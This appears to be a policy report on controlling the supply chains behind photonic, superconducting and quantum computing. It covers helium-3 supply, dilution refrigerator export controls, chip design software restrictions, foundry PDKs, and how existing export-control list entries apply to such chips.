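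Many quantum computers could do without helium-3. Machines that use trapped ions or neutral atoms hold them with electric fields or lasers and have no dilution refrigerator. Photonic quantum computers need to cool only their light detectors, to roughly 1 to 4 kelvin. Some silicon quantum bits also run above 1 kelvin, where helium-4 is enough to cool them. Ivezic's *Helium-3 Alternatives* (2026) reports that the best of these performed operations on pairs of quantum bits with 98.92% accuracy, short of the 99.5% or more needed for practical error correction.

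A shortage could also affect AI indirectly. SEEQC depends on quantum customers, who would order fewer of its digital control chips if they could not cool their processors. The United States might then lose a production line that AI developers would want later.

### Where the gas comes from

Nearly all the helium-3 on sale comes from the decay of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen with a half-life of 12.3 years. In one year, 5.5% of any amount of tritium decays (1 − 2^(−1/12.3)). A gram of tritium contains 0.332 moles of atoms, and each atom that decays becomes one atom of helium-3, so a gram produces 0.018 moles of helium-3 in a year, or about 0.41 litres. One large refrigerator therefore needs the helium-3 that almost 100 grams of tritium produces in a year.

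Thermonuclear weapons contain tritium that technicians must replenish about every five years, according to Physics Today's *DOE begins rationing helium-3*. In the United States, they extract the helium-3 at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, the Department of Energy's only source. Canada gets its helium-3 from power stations. Its reactors use heavy water, in which neutrons turn some of the deuterium into tritium, and operators remove the tritium because it is a radiation hazard. World Nuclear News' *Helium-3 to be extracted from Canadian tritium* (2021) reported that Laurentis Energy Partners was installing equipment to collect helium-3 from tritium stored at the Darlington plant in Ontario. South Korea also removes tritium from heavy water, and Romania is building a plant to do so.

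According to Goodin, the world produces 40,000 litres of helium-3 a year, mostly in Canada, Russia and the United States. Western buyers have had almost no access to the Russian share since 2022. Producing 40,000 litres from a single year's decay would take a stock of 98 kilograms of tritium. Canadian Nuclear Laboratories (2025) put the civilian stock at about 30 kilograms, which yields some 12,000 litres a year. If both estimates are right, the rest comes from weapons tritium and from gas that built up in earlier years.

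The same arithmetic can be used to estimate a country's military tritium stock from its helium-3 production, which can reveal military secrets. Around 2010, American weapons tritium was producing about 8,000 litres of helium-3 a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Helium-3 Shortage* (2011). That rate implies a stock of about 20 kilograms of tritium. For this reason, officials generally treated the size of the helium-3 inventory as classified. GAO's *Managing Critical Isotopes* reports that, according to officials, the resulting lack of communication delayed their response to a shortage.

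That shortage began after the attacks of September 2001, when the United States started installing neutron detectors filled with helium-3 at its borders. The federal stockpile fell from about 235,000 litres in 2001 to 50,000 in 2010. In 2009 officials stopped the public auctions and rationed the gas, giving priority to uses that had no alternative. Auction prices had been $40 to $85 a litre, but some buyers soon paid $2,000. Detector makers then switched to boron and other materials. According to the DOE Isotope Program's *Supply and Demand of Helium-3 (He-3)*, demand reached 70,000 litres a year in 2008, while projected federal demand is now below 6,000.

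The episode shows how directly a government can control helium-3. The US government owned the source, decided who could buy the gas and could change the rules within months. Purification was a second chokepoint, because in 2011 only one American facility, owned by part of the Linde group, was licensed to remove traces of tritium from the raw gas.

### Is there enough for quantum computers?

Ivezic puts the current price of helium-3 at $1,900 to $2,600 a litre in bulk and over $10,000 a litre at the purity refrigerators need. Filling an XLD1000sl would then cost about $100,000 at the bulk price and $400,000 at the purified price. Rob Meyerson, chief executive of Interlune, an American start-up that hopes to mine helium-3 on the Moon, quotes $20 million per kilogram. A kilogram is about 7,500 litres, so his figure is about $2,700 a litre, close to the bulk price, although Ivezic treats it as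 a price for purified gas.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. Ivezic cites annual supply of 22,000 to 30,000 litres and demand of 40,000 to 60,000, which would leave a gap of 10,000 to 38,000 litres. With Goodin's higher production figure, the gap would be at most 20,000 litres, although Western buyers can't use all of that production.

Forecasts of quantum computing's demand for helium-3 are often far too high because they assume that refrigerators use the gas up. A refrigerator recirculates the same helium-3 for as long as it runs, so the industry needs more only to fill new machines and replace gas that leaks. One forecast popular with advocates of lunar mining is 300 to 400 kilograms a year. Ivezic calculates that 400 kilograms would fill about 80,000 new refrigerators, while only a few thousand exist.

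A more realistic estimate can start from Bluefors, which makes about one system a day, according to Narang and Levine. If the factory works 250 days a year and every system is a large dilution refrigerator holding 40 litres of helium-3, Bluefors needs 10,000 litres a year, a quarter of world production. If 3,000 existing machines of the same size each lost 2% of their helium-3 a year, replacing it would take another 2,400 litres.

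Even with recycling, ten thousand additional large refrigerators would take 400,000 litres of helium-3, or ten years of world production. A government that withheld it could slow the growth of a quantum industry, but machines already running would keep working until they leaked or broke down.

### Could anyone replace or increase the supply?

More tritium would increase the helium-3 supply only slowly, because a reactor operator has to make the tritium and then wait for it to decay. The table compares tritium decay with other possible sources.

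| Source | Helium-3 a year | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| All existing civilian tritium | 12,000 litres | Fusion companies want the tritium as fuel |
| Making an extra kilogram of tritium every year | 3,200 litres after ten years, 7,400 eventually | The US weapons programme uses the same reactors |
| All the helium from the world's gas wells, with half of its helium-3 recovered | 19,000 litres | Every large helium plant would need new equipment |
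| Interlune's contract with Bluefors | Up to 10,000 litres from 2028 | Nobody has mined the Moon |

The third row assumes that helium from gas wells contains 0.2 parts per million of helium-3. A plant could separate the two below 2.17 kelvin, where helium-4 becomes a superfluid and flows through pores that hold back helium-3. Ivezic considers this the supply route closest to a working product at today's purified price. But producing 1,000 litres would require processing 10 million cubic metres of helium, about 5% of world output, and no owner of a big plant has announced such a project. Pulsar Helium, which explores for underground gas, says it has found helium-3 at concentrations similar to those in lunar soil. At 10 parts per billion, a litre of helium-3 would require 100,000 cubic metres of gas, so extracting it would probably make sense only as a by-product of ordinary helium production.

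Lunar soil is no richer in helium-3. It contains 10 parts per billion by weight, so a litre takes 13 tonnes of soil and 10,000 litres take 134,000 tonnes, even if the machinery recovers every atom. The Quantum Insider's *Bluefors Enters Deal to Secure Lunar Helium-3 Supply From Interlune* (2025) describes an agreement under which deliveries would run from 2028 to 2037. The contract is worth over $300 million, or about $3,000 a litre if Bluefors takes the full amount.

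Interlune doesn't expect a pilot plant on the Moon until 2029, a year after deliveries are due to start. It also has a small US government grant to separate helium-3 from ordinary helium on Earth, and that helium-3 might fill some early orders. In August 2026 it announced that it had put helium-4 into imitation lunar soil and extracted it again (Interlune, 2026). The next month it raised $5 million, partly for lunar projects other than mining, according to Boyle (2026), in *Interlune raises $5M for initiatives that go beyond mining the moon*. Its contracts are good evidence that refrigerator makers worry about supply.

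Magnetic cooling could remove the need for helium-3. Like the rare-earth beads in small coolers, it uses magnetic atoms that absorb heat as they lose their alignment. A strong magnetic field first aligns the atoms, and they release heat to a warmer stage. The refrigerator then isolates the material from that stage and lowers the field, and the material cools whatever touches it. When the field reaches zero, a single block has to stop cooling and be magnetized again, but several blocks can take turns to cool continuously.

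The German company kiutra has held a demonstration machine below 30 millikelvin this way, with enough wiring for five quantum bits. The machine removed about 3 microwatts of heat at 50 millikelvin, while an XLD1000sl should remove roughly 250 at that temperature. Kiutra's planned X-Type model would come much closer, removing 20 microwatts at 20 millikelvin. The first customers should receive it in 2027. If it performs as specified with all its wiring attached, builders of small quantum computers will have a practical alternative to helium-3. The largest machines will probably need helium-3 for several more years.

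### What happened when governments restricted the refrigerators?

Bluefors, Oxford Instruments in Britain and Janis in the United States dominated the market for dilution refrigerators. Narang and Levine report that Bluefors alone had shipped more than 1,500 by October 2025 and that customers waited six to nine months for one. Bluefors' cryocoolers come from New York State, so the American government has some control over its refrigerators too.

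The United States first restricted particular Chinese buyers through its Entity List. Organisations on the list need a licence for nearly all American goods, and officials usually refuse to grant one. The United States added QuantumCTek, a quantum technology company in Hefei, to the list in November 2021 and many more Chinese quantum organisations in 2024.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export refrigerators that can remove at least 600 microwatts of heat at 100 millikelvin for more than 48 hours, with a presumption of denial for China. Britain, several other European countries, Japan and Canada had introduced similar rules in the preceding months, and the United States exempts partners that do so. The American rule was written for quantum computers, but it also covers pulse-tube coolers that remove at least 1.5 watts at 4.2 kelvin, including some that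 superconducting AI chips would use.

According to Alavi and Guryanova, China announced a breakthrough in dilution refrigerators in 2023 and was mass-producing them by 2024, ending its reliance on foreign machines. Their evidence comes largely from Chinese state media, and "mass production" may mean only dozens of machines because the industry is so small. Hefei Zhileng Cryogenic Technology was assembling refrigerators in April 2025, but reliable production figures are hard to find.

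One of the early Chinese machines, QuantumCTek's ez-Q Fridge, runs below 10 millikelvin and removes about 450 microwatts at 100 millikelvin. That is less than half as much as an XLD1000sl removes and about a seventh as much as KIDE, Bluefors' 3,000-microwatt platform for processors with over 1,000 quantum bits. It is also below the 600-microwatt limit, so the ez-Q Fridge competes with Western models that many Chinese laboratories could still buy after September 2024. Chinese companies have since advertised stronger refrigerators. Laboratories care just as much about whether a machine runs for months without a fault, and the cooling power on a specification sheet is little guide to that.

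### Did the controls speed China up or slow it down?

*Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain* (Huber, 2025), a commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the controls sped up the development of China's own supply chain. Before the controls, Chinese suppliers struggled to persuade laboratories to choose an unproven local machine over an established foreign one. The controls took away the foreign option, so laboratories had to buy locally and help their suppliers improve. Local companies could also repair equipment on site, while a foreign machine might have to go back to Europe or the United States. A quantum supply chain is also easier to copy than the much deeper one for advanced chips.

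The dates only partly support this argument. China announced its refrigerators in 2023 and early 2024, before the September rule, so the rule cannot have started the effort. Huber acknowledges that strong government support had laid the groundwork years earlier, and that China had seen signs of American quantum controls since 2018. The threat of controls may therefore have mattered more than the controls themselves. But China subsidises many industries that face no such threat, and might have paid for its own refrigerators anyway.

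Controls can also delay a country's research even if they help its suppliers. Huber agrees that they temporarily slowed China's quantum progress and disrupted its hardware and the development of its talent. Laboratories lose time for experiments while they get new refrigerators working. Narang and Levine warn that an interruption in refrigerator supply would halt American work on superconducting quantum computers within months. The same should be true of a Chinese laboratory without a good domestic alternative, especially for the largest machines.

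China announced a superconducting computer with 504 quantum bits in December 2024, three months after the rule. This is weak evidence that the controls failed, because the developers had probably bought or built their refrigerator before the rule, and the number of quantum bits is a poor measure of their quality.

Purchasing records would be more useful. If Chinese laboratories were already switching to local refrigerators before 2024 and continued at the same pace, the controls added little. A sudden jump afterwards would support Huber. Researchers could also compare machines just above and just below the 600-microwatt limit, leaving out buyers on the Entity List. If buyers switched faster above the limit, that would suggest the controls were responsible. If they switched at the same rate on both sides, subsidies, price or service would be a more likely explanation.

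Lasers used in quantum experiments face weaker restrictions than refrigerators, so they offer another comparison. Huber notes that the Chinese company Precilaser won domestic customers for these lasers and exported nearly a hundred sets to Harvard University. If Chinese lasers displaced foreign ones as quickly as Chinese refrigerators did, export controls would be a less convincing explanation for the switch in refrigerators. Measuring how much the controls delayed Chinese laboratories would require knowing how long they waited for refrigerators and how often the machines failed. Sales in countries where buyers can freely choose Bluefors would show whether Chinese makers had caught up.

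On present evidence, the controls probably helped Chinese makers win customers sooner and delayed some of China's larger quantum projects, perhaps by a year or two. Whether that was worthwhile depends on when quantum computers become useful. Huber expects some of the most important applications to be more than ten years away, which would give China plenty of time to recover. A similar delay would matter more for a technology close to becoming important.

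### China still needs the gas

Chinese refrigerators need helium-3, as Finnish ones do. China had virtually no domestic supply and relied almost entirely on Russia and the United States, according to The Quantum Insider's *China’s Research Advance Could Allow Non-Helium Cooling of Quantum Computers* (2024). If Chinese companies made 100 large refrigerators a year, they would need 4,000 litres of helium-3, a tenth of world production.

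The Nuclear Suppliers Group already lists helium-3 for export controls and exempts only products that contain less than a gram. An XLD1000sl dilution refrigerator holds over 5 grams. The United States could therefore refuse to sell China the gas as well as the refrigerators, but Russia could still supply it. The gas would also be easy to smuggle, since 40 litres compressed to 100 atmospheres fit in a half-litre bottle.

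China could develop its own sources of helium-3 from its nuclear weapons and its two heavy-water reactors at Qinshan, which have been producing tritium for more than twenty years. If each reactor makes about 100 grams a year and the operator has kept it all, the accumulated tritium now decays into roughly 1,000 litres of helium-3 a year, though China would need a plant to extract it.

Chinese scientists are also working on magnetic cooling. Peng's *As US-China tech war heats up, scientists find new material* described a promising material from a Chinese-led team, and New Atlas' *New supercool alloy could take the heat off helium-3* reported in 2026 on a Chinese alloy. Turning either material into a refrigerator that can cool hundreds of quantum bits will take much longer than finding it did.

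## Could governments control the design software?

The United States could cut foreign customers off from most of the leading commercial design software, but it would struggle to stop them from designing photonic or superconducting chips. Free programs do much of the same work, and old copies keep running. A foundry's process design kit (PDK), the files containing the design rules and tested components for its production line, is harder to replace.

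### From light simulation to factory files

A photonic design starts with single components, such as a splitter. The software divides the component into a grid of tiny cells and uses Maxwell's equations to calculate how the electric and magnetic fields in each cell change over time. With cells 20 nanometres across, a component 20 micrometres long, 5 wide and 2 high contains 25 million cells. Simulating the light's path from one end to the other takes about 7,000 time steps. Halving the cell width makes the simulation take 16 times as long, because there are eight times as many cells and twice as many steps. Ordinary circuit simulators avoid this calculation by treating a wire as little more than a resistance and a capacitance.

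Nobody could simulate a whole processor this way. Designers instead reduce each component to a small table of numbers, called S-parameters, which show how much light passes from each port to every other port and how much its phase shifts. A circuit simulator then combines the tables.

The next step is the layout, a drawing of every shape on the chip. At an effective refractive index of 2.4, lengthening a waveguide by 0.65 micrometres delays the light by a full wavelength, so the designer has to put the drawn lengths back into the circuit simulation and run it again. *Toward Intelligent Electronic-Photonic Design Automation for Large-Scale Photonic Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes the usual process as sequential and largely manual. According to *Accelerating Photonic Integrated Circuit Design* (2025), many designers start with the layout and draw a circuit diagram only when they want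 to simulate the circuit.

Before the design goes to the foundry, one program checks the layout against the foundry's rules, such as the narrowest allowed gap, and another checks that it matches the circuit diagram. Software for electronic chips expects mostly straight lines and right angles, but waveguides have to curve because light leaks out at sharp corners. *Photonics design tool for advanced CMOS nodes* (Alloatti, Wade and colleagues, 2015) describes a program that runs inside Cadence's layout software, turns each curve into a fine staircase and removes the rule violations. The team faced 10,000 to 50,000 rules when they put photonic components on the same chip as advanced transistors. The foundry receives a file, usually in a format called GDSII, that lists the shapes on every layer.

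### From a junction to a superconducting circuit

Ordinary circuit simulators usually have no model of a Josephson junction. They also solve for voltages, and as *Modeling flux-quantizing Josephson junction circuits in Keysight ADS* (2024) explains, voltages alone don't show whether a superconducting loop is storing a 1 or a 0. The loop has to hold a whole number of flux quanta. If its inductance is 20 picohenries, it carries no current when it is empty (a 0) and 103 microamperes when it holds one quantum (a 1), but the voltage is zero in both cases. The paper adds junction and inductor models with an extra terminal for flux to a commercial simulator from the American company Keysight. The free simulators JoSIM and WRspice have junctions built in.

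The software must also handle timing differently. In an ordinary chip, a signal may pass through a dozen gates between two ticks of the clock, and the software checks only that it arrives in time. In the superconducting circuits described earlier, almost every gate needs its own clock pulse. At 30 gigahertz the pulses are 33 picoseconds apart and travel roughly a tenth of a millimetre per picosecond, so an extra millimetre of line uses up almost a third of the time available. The software has to lay out the circuit so that a pulse reaches each gate at the right moment, and add the storage elements and splitters that the circuit needs.

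The layout software then has to give each loop the right inductance. InductEx, from the South African company SUN Magnetics, calculates inductances from the shapes in the layout, as *Simulation of Quantum Computers* (2024) notes. The equivalent tools for ordinary chips deal mainly with resistance and capacitance.

In 2019 no single software package covered every step of designing a superconducting circuit. Each team had written its own tools and lost time converting files between them, according to *JOINUS* (2019). SuperTools, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, aimed to fill this gap. One of its teams, ColdFlux, included Stellenbosch University in South Africa, which developed JoSIM and gives it away, so the United States can't withhold the tool despite having paid for it.

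The design software is still weak, which slows American designers as much as anyone else. Lincoln Laboratory's researchers blame the software for logic cells that are a thirtieth as dense as their factory can make.

### Who supplies the commercial tools?

| Software | Owner | Country | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lumerical | Synopsys | United States; developed in Canada | Simulating light and photonic circuits |
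| RSoft | Keysight | United States | Simulating light |
| Tidy3D | Flexcompute | United States | Simulating light, in the company's cloud |
| Virtuoso | Cadence | United States | Laying out electronics and photonics together |
| Calibre | Siemens | Germany, with the software unit based in the United States | Checking layouts |
| IPKISS | Luceda | Belgium | Photonic layout and circuit simulation |
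| HFSS | Synopsys | United States | Simulating fields in superconducting quantum chips |
| InductEx | SUN Magnetics | South Africa | Calculating superconducting inductances |

Synopsys acquired Lumerical and HFSS when it finished buying Ansys in July 2025. The US Federal Trade Commission had alleged that the $35 billion merger would raise prices, because both companies sold photonic software. The FTC made Synopsys sell its own optical and photonic tools, including RSoft, to Keysight, Signal Integrity Journal reported. The sale preserved competition but did not reduce the US government's control, because both suppliers are American.

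Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens have over 85% of the world market for chip design software in general, known as electronic design automation (EDA), according to *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026). That share is a poor guide to photonics, where Luceda, Flexcompute and free programs matter more.

### What can free and Chinese tools replace?

Meep, a free program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, solves the same equations as Lumerical. It can replace Lumerical for components that only guide or split light. Designers of silicon modulators also have to model how charge moves through them, which Lumerical does but Meep doesn't.

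Designers can do layout with gdsfactory, a free set of Python tools. *AI Agents for Photonic Integrated Circuit Design Automation* (2025) tested it on 118 circuits, and with default settings it connected all the components in 74 of them (63%). A person could probably fix many of the others by hand. But a processor has thousands of connections, too many to fix that way, so its designers would have to write a lot of their own software.

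JoSIM and WRspice can replace commercial simulators for single superconducting gates and small circuits, but they don't arrange a million junctions on a chip. gdsfactory also has a kit for superconducting chips, listed in *Quantum Chip Paradigm Framework* (2026), but the kit contains microwave components for quantum computers, not clocked logic gates.

China has photonic design software companies, including Latitude Design Automation and Max-Optics. Few independent comparisons with Lumerical exist, so it is hard to say how well their products would replace it. More is known about Chinese software for designing ordinary electronic chips, which photonic processors need for control. Huawei and local companies built tools for 14-nanometre and older processes and finished validating them in 2023, according to TrendForce. Those tools should be able to handle a 28-nanometre control chip like the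 one in Lightelligence's PACE, though perhaps not Lightmatter's 12-nanometre ones.

### Five weeks without updates

The United States tried controlling design software in 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote to Cadence on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May, and also contacted Siemens. The companies then needed a licence to supply chip design software to anyone in China, or to Chinese military users anywhere. Officials had normally used such letters to name particular customers, and Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) describes applying one to a whole country as novel.

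Synopsys stopped sales and new orders in China and shut Chinese customers out of its support website, according to an internal letter reported by the Taipei Times (2025). The halt also applied to foreign companies' staff at Chinese sites. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Cadence and Siemens blocked downloads and updates. Software already installed kept working.

Presidents Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, and some Chinese engineers soon regained access to the support websites, according to Tom's Hardware. By mid-June Synopsys was again selling some hardware and ready-made circuit designs in China, but not its main software. BIS withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, 34 days after Synopsys received them (Synopsys, 2025). Yicai Global's *Chinese Chipmakers See Relief as US Lifts EDA Tool Curbs* pointed out that Chinese companies on the Entity List still needed individual licences.

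China also had leverage. Its competition regulator was holding up Synopsys's merger with Ansys while the restrictions lasted, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Synopsys completed the merger 15 days after BIS lifted the restrictions. The dates suggest a bargain, though the two governments were also negotiating over rare earths.

Chinese software companies saw an opportunity. UniVista, in Shanghai, offered free trials within days (Ma, 2025, *Chinese EDA firm offers free access amid US chip software restrictions*). Empyrean said it wanted to join the world's top suppliers (TechNode, 2025). That August, the memory makers CXMT and YMTC were adopting domestic tools (Li, *China's memory makers adopt domestic EDA*).

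It is less clear how much business moved to Chinese suppliers. TrendForce put China's self-sufficiency in design software at just over 10% in 2024, and Empyrean's profit was falling by April 2026, according to DIGITIMES Asia's *Empyrean draws retail inflows while profit falls, testing China EDA valuations*. Synopsys' revenue in China, excluding Ansys, fell 22% in its 2025 financial year, according to the research site PolicyRisk. Losing every sale there for 34 days would explain a drop of only about 9%, so other controls, weak demand or departing customers must account for the rest.

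In October 2026, Synopsys was looking for Chinese AI laboratories to help it build design tools for the local market, according to IT之家's *新思科技拟寻求与中国AI实验室合作* (2026).

The restriction left a gap in photonics. In May 2025 RSoft belonged to Synopsys, one of the three companies known to have received letters, but Lumerical belonged to Ansys, which was not among them. Synopsys now owns Lumerical, and Keysight owns RSoft. If BIS sent the same letters again, it would miss RSoft unless it also wrote to Keysight. It might not reach Lumerical either, because the letters covered only software in export category 3D991. Ansys puts HFSS in that category but most of its products in a catch-all class that the letters did not mention.

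### Keys, old copies and stolen ones

Most commercial design software runs only with a licence key, a code that the supplier issues for a limited time. According to TrendForce, Synopsys' contracts typically last two to three and a half years, and customers need a new key each year. If renewals are spread evenly over the year, about one customer in eleven would have needed a new key during the 34 days.

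Since December 2024, American rules have treated a key that renews a software licence like the software it unlocks, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. On that reading, a customer could lose its software at the next yearly renewal, possibly in the middle of a design. A Chinese report cited by TrendForce therefore looks too optimistic in saying that customers could keep using the software until their contracts ended.

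Cloud software gives a government the most control. Flexcompute runs Tidy3D on its own computers, so it could cut a customer off the same day, and it keeps a record of who uses the program.

An installed copy with a long-lasting key is at the other extreme. It gets no updates, which is a serious problem for a company designing the newest GPUs, because each new manufacturing process needs new versions of the tools. A photonic designer would suffer less, because a five-year-old simulator still gives good results. Maxwell's equations don't change, and photonic foundries mostly use older equipment.

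Keys make stolen software less useful. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems*, gaps in Cadence's systems let Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chip maker Mikron download its software after they were added to the Entity List, but they never received keys for most of those downloads. Cracked copies would get around this by skipping the key check, but it is hard to know how common they are.

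A Chinese military university on the Entity List got around export controls by buying under a false name. From 2015 to 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary supplied about $45 million of goods to "Central South CAD Center", an alias of the university. The customer's address did not exist but closely matched one on the university's campus. Only $2.6 million of the sales were software, and most of the rest were ready-made circuit designs and hardware for testing chip designs. Cadence paid BIS a $95 million penalty in July 2025.

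The case supports Reinsch and Junusova's view, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, that weak enforcement is a bigger threat to the United States than Chinese customers replacing American tools. An alliance of design-software companies helped fund their study.

### Is control over PDKs really control over foundries?

Governments could mostly control the design software. A PDK includes figures such as how much light a waveguide loses and how much its width varies, which the foundry learns by making and measuring many wafers. A designer needs figures from the line that will make the chip because, as shown earlier, a width error of one nanometre can disturb an interferometer badly.

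AI may make this difference between software and PDKs more important. IT之家 reports a widespread view that AI could replace design software, and AI could help a small team write a simulator or a layout program. But it can't work out a particular factory's errors without measurements.

A PDK secretly obtained from GlobalFoundries would be of limited use to a Chinese designer without access to GlobalFoundries' factory. Another foundry's silicon film may be thicker and its etching different, so the designer would have to adapt every component. A designer with access to the factory but no PDK would be better off, because they could simulate components from scratch, order test wafers, measure them and try again. That would probably take a year or more, but it would work. Some research lines, such as the University of Southampton's Cornerstone, publish their PDKs.

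The software companies also depend on foundries. Synopsys warns investors that its products could become less attractive if it lost access to foundries' processes. A Chinese toolmaker faces the same problem with any foreign foundry that won't share its data.

PDKs may be more useful for monitoring projects than for blocking them. To get one, a designer usually has to give a name and sign a confidentiality agreement, often many months before submitting a design. If a government required foundries to check customers at that stage, it would learn of a project long before any chips existed. Once the designer has the files, they are as easy to copy as any others.

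American officials already put much of the burden on factories. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes it harder for foundries and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip from certain foreign designers is not a restricted AI chip, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A government's control over PDKs is also limited to the foundries it controls. CUMEC in Chongqing can give Chinese photonic designers a kit for its own production line, and SIMIT in Shanghai can do the same for designers of superconducting chips.

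## Which laws already reach these inputs, and whom else would a control hit?

Export-control lists already cover superconducting digital chips, some neuromorphic chips and a few photonic ones. Officials wrote most of these entries decades ago, so the entries cover laboratory samples and can miss large machines. The lists cover the inputs unevenly, and nearly all of the inputs go mainly to buyers outside these three fields.

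### What counts as an optical or neural computer?

The 42 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list by consensus and license exports under their own laws. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items referred to in Article 3 of this Regulation* (2025) puts that list into EU law, along with the lists of other groups such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The EU list follows the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The United States gives matching entries the same numbers. Russia is a member of the Arrangement and can block changes, which is partly why the United States and its partners introduced their 2024 quantum controls separately.

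Entry 4A004 names systolic array computers, neural computers and optical computers. It sets no minimum speed, so everything depends on the definitions.

An optical computer uses light to represent data, and its "computational logic elements are based on directly coupled optical devices". A photonic processor clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is arguable. In a mesh of interferometers, light passes straight from one optical component to the next, but electronics handle the memory, the control and most steps other than multiplication.

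A neural computer mimics neurons and has hardware that can change the weights and number of its connections "based on previous data". Intel's Loihi 2 plausibly qualifies because it can learn on the chip, but IBM's NorthPole probably doesn't because its weights stay fixed while it runs. A small sensor that learns could therefore need a licence even if a rack of 288 NorthPole chips would not.

The systolic array definition covers only arrays in which the user can control the flow of data at each logic gate. Google's AI chips multiply matrices in a systolic array, but they fall outside the definition because users don't have that control.

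One entry under 3A001 covers optical chips for signal processing that contain a laser, a detector and waveguides. Signal processing includes convolutions and Fourier transforms, which photonic processors perform. Designers can avoid this entry by moving the laser off the chip, as many already do. Another entry consists only of the words "neural network integrated circuits". American officials evidently don't apply it to every AI chip, since Nvidia could sell its best GPUs to China without a licence until 2022.

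### A Josephson junction against the threshold

Entry 3A001.d covers superconducting digital circuits if a gate's delay multiplied by its power is less than 10⁻¹⁴ joules. This product is roughly the energy a gate uses each time it switches.

When a junction with a critical current of 100 microamperes switches, it releases energy equal to the current times one flux quantum, or 10⁻⁴ × 2.07 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is about 50,000 times below the threshold. If ten such junctions switch in one gate, the total is still about 5,000 times below the threshold.

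Older superconducting circuits also lose power continuously in the resistors that feed them. At a typical supply of 2.5 millivolts, ten junctions use about 2.5 microwatts. Over a 10-picosecond delay, that comes to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, or 1/400 of the threshold.

The entry therefore covers practically every superconducting digital chip, including a student's test circuit with a single gate. A company needs an American licence to send one to China, and the government could refuse that licence under existing law. The analog superconducting networks that imec and Great Sky are developing might not be covered, because this part of the entry applies only to digital circuits.

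### Would the AI chip rule count a photonic processor?

The American rule for AI chips, entry 3A090, scores each chip by multiplying its trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 990 × 16, or 15,840. The rule covers data-centre chips that score 4,800 or more, and some that score at least 1,600 if their performance per square millimetre is high enough.

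The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) explicitly counted analog units, treating each of their operations as an 8-bit one. A revision in the Federal Register (2023) replaced the relevant paragraphs with simpler ones for chips that have "one or more digital processing units". On a narrow reading, analog arithmetic no longer counts. But a chip's score is the total over all its processing units, so officials could argue that analog units still count in any package that also has a digital unit.

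The table uses the broader reading and assumes 8 bits for PACE and ACCEL.

| Processor | Trillion operations per second | Bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightelligence's PACE | 8.2 | 8 | 66 |
| Lightmatter's processor | 65.5 | 16 | 1,048 |
| IBM's NorthPole (fully digital) | 200 | 8 | 1,600 |
| Nvidia's H100 (fully digital) | 990 | 16 | 15,840 |
| Tsinghua University's ACCEL | 4,600 | 8 | 36,800 |

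Lightmatter's processor falls below the limits under either reading, but a processor five times as fast would need a licence under the broad reading. ACCEL would score more than twice as high as an H100, but peak speed is a poor measure for a machine whose optics are mostly fixed.

NorthPole's score reaches the lower limit of 1,600, but its area of 800 square millimetres gives it a density of 2, below the 3.2 at which the rule covers a chip with that score. The rule therefore covers none of the chips in a rack of 288, although their combined score equals that of 29 H100s.

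A photonic processor's electronics could still bring it under the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) presumes that logic chips made on 16-nanometre or finer processes are restricted AI chips. One way to rebut this presumption is for an approved company to confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Lightmatter's package has 50 billion transistors made on a 12-nanometre process, so Lightmatter would need another way to rebut the presumption.

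American officials have had to replace a performance measure before. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) criticised the old formula for ignoring differences between architectures and for overstating some computers' scientific ability, by up to a factor of two, because it counted operations on short numbers. The new formula counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, so it gives a 16-bit photonic processor a score of zero, even though AI turned out to run on short numbers.

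### Which inputs are on a list?

The Wassenaar list covers wafers on which a manufacturer has grown several layers of indium or gallium compounds, including most wafers for indium phosphide lasers. It also covers very pure trimethylindium, which China also requires a licence to export, so a laser maker's purchase may need government permission whether it buys from China or from a Wassenaar member.

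Existing export controls don't cover most of the finished lasers. Wassenaar lists an individual semiconductor laser of this kind only if it emits more than 1.5 watts at wavelengths up to 1,510 nanometres, or more than 0.5 watts at longer ones. The strongest lasers discussed earlier for photonic chips emit about 0.3 watts. The United States could restrict them under its own law, but Japan would have to do the same for the restriction to work.

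Raw gallium and germanium are on China's list but not Wassenaar's. Neither side lists silicon-on-insulator wafers for photonics or ordinary niobium.

### How American law follows a product abroad

American export law reaches foreign-made products in two ways, and the simpler one is based on their parts. A foreign product generally needs an American licence to be shipped to China if more than 25% of its value consists of American parts that would themselves need one. Suppose a Finnish refrigerator sells for $1 million and contains two American coolers worth $50,000 each. Its American share is 10%, so this rule doesn't apply, although Finland may require its own licence.

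The foreign direct product rule can cover a product if its manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or equipment based on them. Whether the rule applies also depends on what the product is and who will receive it. The United States widened the rule for advanced chips in October 2022, which is how it can restrict GPUs made in Taiwan.

Nearly every silicon photonics foundry outside China probably meets the first condition, because they use machines from American companies such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. A photonic chip often won't meet the second because it isn't a listed product. For Huawei and some other companies on the Entity List, the rule covers far more kinds of product. If Tower made a photonic chip in Israel for Huawei, it would probably need an American licence, but the same chip made for an ordinary Chinese university might not need one.

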